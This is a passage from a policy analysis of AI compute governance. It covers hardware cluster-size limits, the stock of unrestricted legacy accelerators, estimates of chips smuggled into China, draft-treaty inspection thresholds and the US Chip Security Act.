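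Scher and Thiergart suggest supervised clusters for image and video services. The links in these clusters no longer restrict anything, so the limit is only as good as the supervision. If supervision failed at a site with 16,384 H100s, the owner could reach 10^24 operations in two days. Supervision is also intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with temporary access to a developer's code might have to live on site, with restricted communication to their home country. A weather service might accept such inspectors because its code contains few secrets, but an AI company or a military laboratory would have much more to lose.

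## Accelerators already sold without link restrictions

Even if every manufacturer built link restrictions into new chips starting tomorrow, owners could still link the accelerators they already have into clusters of any size. How much this matters depends on how many unrestricted accelerators there are, who has them and how long they stay useful.

### The existing stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Google has around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This implies a world total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock will probably be about 50 million at the end of 2026.

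At 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s can perform 5 × 10^26 operations in five months, about as many as Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. The existing stock of accelerators would be enough for 500 such training runs at once if its owners used it for nothing else.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments by maker for the last quarter of 2025. The final column shows how long each maker would take, at that rate, to ship enough chips for one 100,000-H100 cluster.

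| Maker | H100 equivalents shipped | Share | Days per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 3 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 9 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 41 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 42 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 70 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Ten percent of 50 million H100 equivalents would be 5 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backward from demand and estimates only 2.8 million, which is still enough for 28 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

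### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate and every new chip has the restriction, the legacy share t months after the switch is 2^(−t/9). The last column of the table shows the share if sales stop growing on the day of the switch.

| Time after the switch | Legacy share if sales keep doubling | Legacy share if sales stay flat |
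|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 52% |
| 2 years | 16% | 35% |
| 3 years | 6% | 27% |

Legacy chips' share of the stock falls because the total grows, but the chips remain. If the switch happened at the end of 2026, legacy chips would make up only 6% of the stock three years later but still total 50 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, one of the largest users of AI chips, had about 1.7 million.

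Delay would greatly increase the number of unrestricted accelerators already sold. Petrie and Aarne expect that building FlexHEG into all leading accelerators will take one to four years, and manufacturers would go on selling unrestricted chips in the meantime. At the current growth rate, each year of delay adds more unrestricted capacity than all previous years combined, and the legacy stock would reach 126 million H100 equivalents after one year and about 2 billion after four. Growth that fast may not last four years. Even so, a regulator would gain more from a simple restriction ready in a year than from a better one that took three.

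Old chips also remain usable for years. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If chips went out of use only when they failed permanently, and did so at the rate used earlier for repairs (four a year per 128 chips), 73% would still work after ten years. Companies usually replace chips sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A state that wanted unrestricted chips could accept the higher electricity costs and buy the ones companies discarded. A second-hand A100 cost $1,900 in March 2026.

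If the limit is meant to stop a state from overtaking the leading developers, 50 million old chips will be less of a concern in 2030, because the leaders will be using far more computing power and the old chips will be a smaller share of the total. That share doesn't matter if the limit is meant to keep everyone below a fixed amount of training computation. The old chips can reach 10^26 operations as easily in 2030 as in 2026, and better algorithms will by then produce a more capable model from the same computation.

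### The lowest useful limit

Petrie and colleagues conclude in their FlexHEG proposal that a cluster-size limit on new chips has little purpose if people can already build larger clusters from unrestricted chips. The limit would confine honest buyers to small clusters, while anyone planning a forbidden run would use old chips.

The size of that cluster depends on the buyer. One vendor in China's gray market told the *New York Times* about an order of 2,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks, compared with eight months for a pod of 128. Limiting new chips to pods of 128 would barely constrain that buyer. But a company without gray-market contacts, in a country with few accelerators, might struggle to find 200 unrestricted chips.

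The argument is sound for the first few years, but it would be a mistake to build the limit it supports permanently into the hardware. A limit of 2,000 chips, chosen because of the unrestricted chips already sold, would still apply after most of those chips had worn out. With an adjustable cap, an authority could set the limit high at first and lower it as old chips left service. FlexHEG's permanent fallback firmware would prevent that adjustment.

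A cap on cluster size can also be useful when older, unrestricted chips could form a larger cluster, if assembling them would be slow or conspicuous. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers draw roughly twice the power of their chips, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. Inspectors could hardly miss a site that large. A cluster of 2,000 needs less than 3 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use.

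### What to do with the old chips

A government can't add a tamper-proof enclosure and a new root of trust to 50 million H100 equivalents with a software update. Four other options are more realistic. The costs below are rough estimates for the whole stock.

| Response | What owners must do | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and inspection | Declare their chips and admit inspectors | An owner can leave chips off the register | Mostly staff |
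| Monitored sites | Move large clusters to declared data centers | Hidden clusters stay hidden | Transport, lost working time and new buildings |
| External limiters | Install one at each pod | The owner can try to bypass it | About 390,000 devices for pods as fast as 128 H100s |
| Buyback or destruction | Hand over their chips | A state planning to cheat keeps some | $300 billion to $1.25 trillion |

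Registration is the obvious first step because a few companies own most of the stock. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and these companies could account for their share from their own records. The other 29%, almost 6 million H100 equivalents, was spread over many smaller owners, and inspectors would have to do most of their work there.

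Of these options, only external limiters, installed in the network between pods, would slow training on old chips without taking the chips away. They also have the same weaknesses as any device in a building the owner controls.

The higher buyback estimate assumes $25,000 per H100 equivalent. The lower one assumes about $6,000, based on the secondhand price of an A100, which has about a third of an H100's speed. Buying back the whole stock is implausible at either price, and a government that announced such a purchase would drive the price up. But it would be cheap to require owners to destroy chips when they retire them, which would cost the owners little and cut off supply to the secondhand market.

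### The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines registration with monitored sites. Clusters faster than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors could check their use, while slower clusters could stay where they were. Because the threshold is based on computing speed, it covers old chips as well as new ones and requires no special hardware.

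A university laboratory with 60 A100s, which together are as fast as 19 H100s, would have to move them to a declared site or give up ten. If it gave up ten, it could keep using the other 50 without inspections.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform that many, so no single cluster below the size threshold could break the ban in a reasonable time.

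Rahman objects that a developer could use several sites below the threshold. In his simulations, two such sites are enough for 10^24 operations within about two years, and 34 are enough for 10^25. He also objects to measuring only speed, because A100s offer more memory below the same threshold. He would add a memory limit of 1,280 GB.

Both objections are stronger for legacy chips than for new ones. The A100 is a cheap, widely available legacy chip, and no manufacturer can add a restriction to it now. A built-in limit on outside bandwidth could at least obstruct the exchange of updates between small sites using new chips, but sites using old chips could exchange them over any internet connection.

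Rahman's memory limit would help mainly by increasing the number of sites needed, about fivefold for a model of equal quality. Suppose inspectors or informants have a 1% chance of discovering any given site each year, a figure invented for illustration. Over two years, a run with 34 sites has a 50% chance of having at least one discovered, while a run with 170 has a 97% chance. A lower threshold can therefore work even if it makes the hardware only slightly more expensive. It would not help much against the two-site run, which has a 4% chance of discovery.

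Lowering the threshold to eight H100s would double the number of sites again and bring single servers under international inspection, including those at many universities and hospitals. The draft's threshold seems a reasonable compromise for catching large runs, but not for enforcing the ban at 10^24 operations.

### Smuggled chips

A register based on sales records would miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

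Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion or disappearance of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave 530,000. For the second, Epoch AI multiplied the number of gray-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who bypass them, which gave 700,000.

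The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. But two other analyses are broadly consistent with the result. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, and a ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. Customs records also suggest a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

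The median estimate is enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100s. Building even one would be difficult if the chips had gone to hundreds of buyers in orders of 200 or 300. But two alleged schemes, one involving Supermicro servers and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. If those allegations are true, some of the chips may have moved in very large batches.

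A built-in limit would make smuggling new chips less valuable, because the chips would still be restricted after they were smuggled. A smuggler who diverted a thousand Fixed Set pods would deliver a thousand separate pods rather than one large cluster. The limit would also make older, unrestricted chips more valuable to smugglers, so governments would need to watch sales of used chips more closely than they do now.

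### Makers outside the agreement and gaming cards

American companies shipped 97% of the computing power in Voronoi's table, so US law could cover nearly all new accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main exception, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips.

These percentages understate what Huawei could contribute to a forbidden run. In late 2025, Huawei was shipping enough chips every ten weeks to match a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 1% of its 2028 output would be more than 4% of its 2025 output. A limit that only American companies adopted would therefore slow China's expansion but not prevent China from building a few very large unrestricted clusters. A treaty would have to require China to apply the same limit to Huawei's chips, with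 inspectors at the factories.

The 50 million figure excludes consumer graphics cards, because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 GB of memory, no NVLink, and about a sixth of the H100's speed at 16-bit training. It takes 96 of these cards to match the speed of 16 H100s, but Rahman's memory limit would already apply to 54.

Matching 100,000 H100s would take 600,000 of these gaming cards, with slow connections between them and much higher running costs. They are therefore poorly suited to very large training runs and better suited to small hidden sites. Nobody could realistically register the millions already in people's homes, so a treaty would have to allow people to own one or two and rely on detecting unusually large purchases.

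### The US Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate would add it and two other chip export bills to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to attach three such bills, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day. Congress had not yet released the final text.

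*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the act, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as is practicable with existing techniques, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

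The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. To get a location signal, a trusted server could send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds of the challenge means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server.

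The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls the inspections "periodic" and doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler could borrow the missing chips back before the inspectors arrived.

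The quoted text would not limit the speed of a chip's links or the size of a cluster. A foreign buyer could connect 100,000 approved chips in one building, as long as they stayed at the location listed in the license. The act also would not cover chips that remain in the United States, which has most of the world's supply.

The act's requirement would not apply to a legacy chip abroad that stays with its present owner, but the March wording could cover one that someone resells or re-exports after the deadline. Commerce could allow inspections instead for such chips, since many can't support a location signal. If the act becomes law in December 2026, the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, and by then the world's stock of unrestricted chips could be two and a half times as large.
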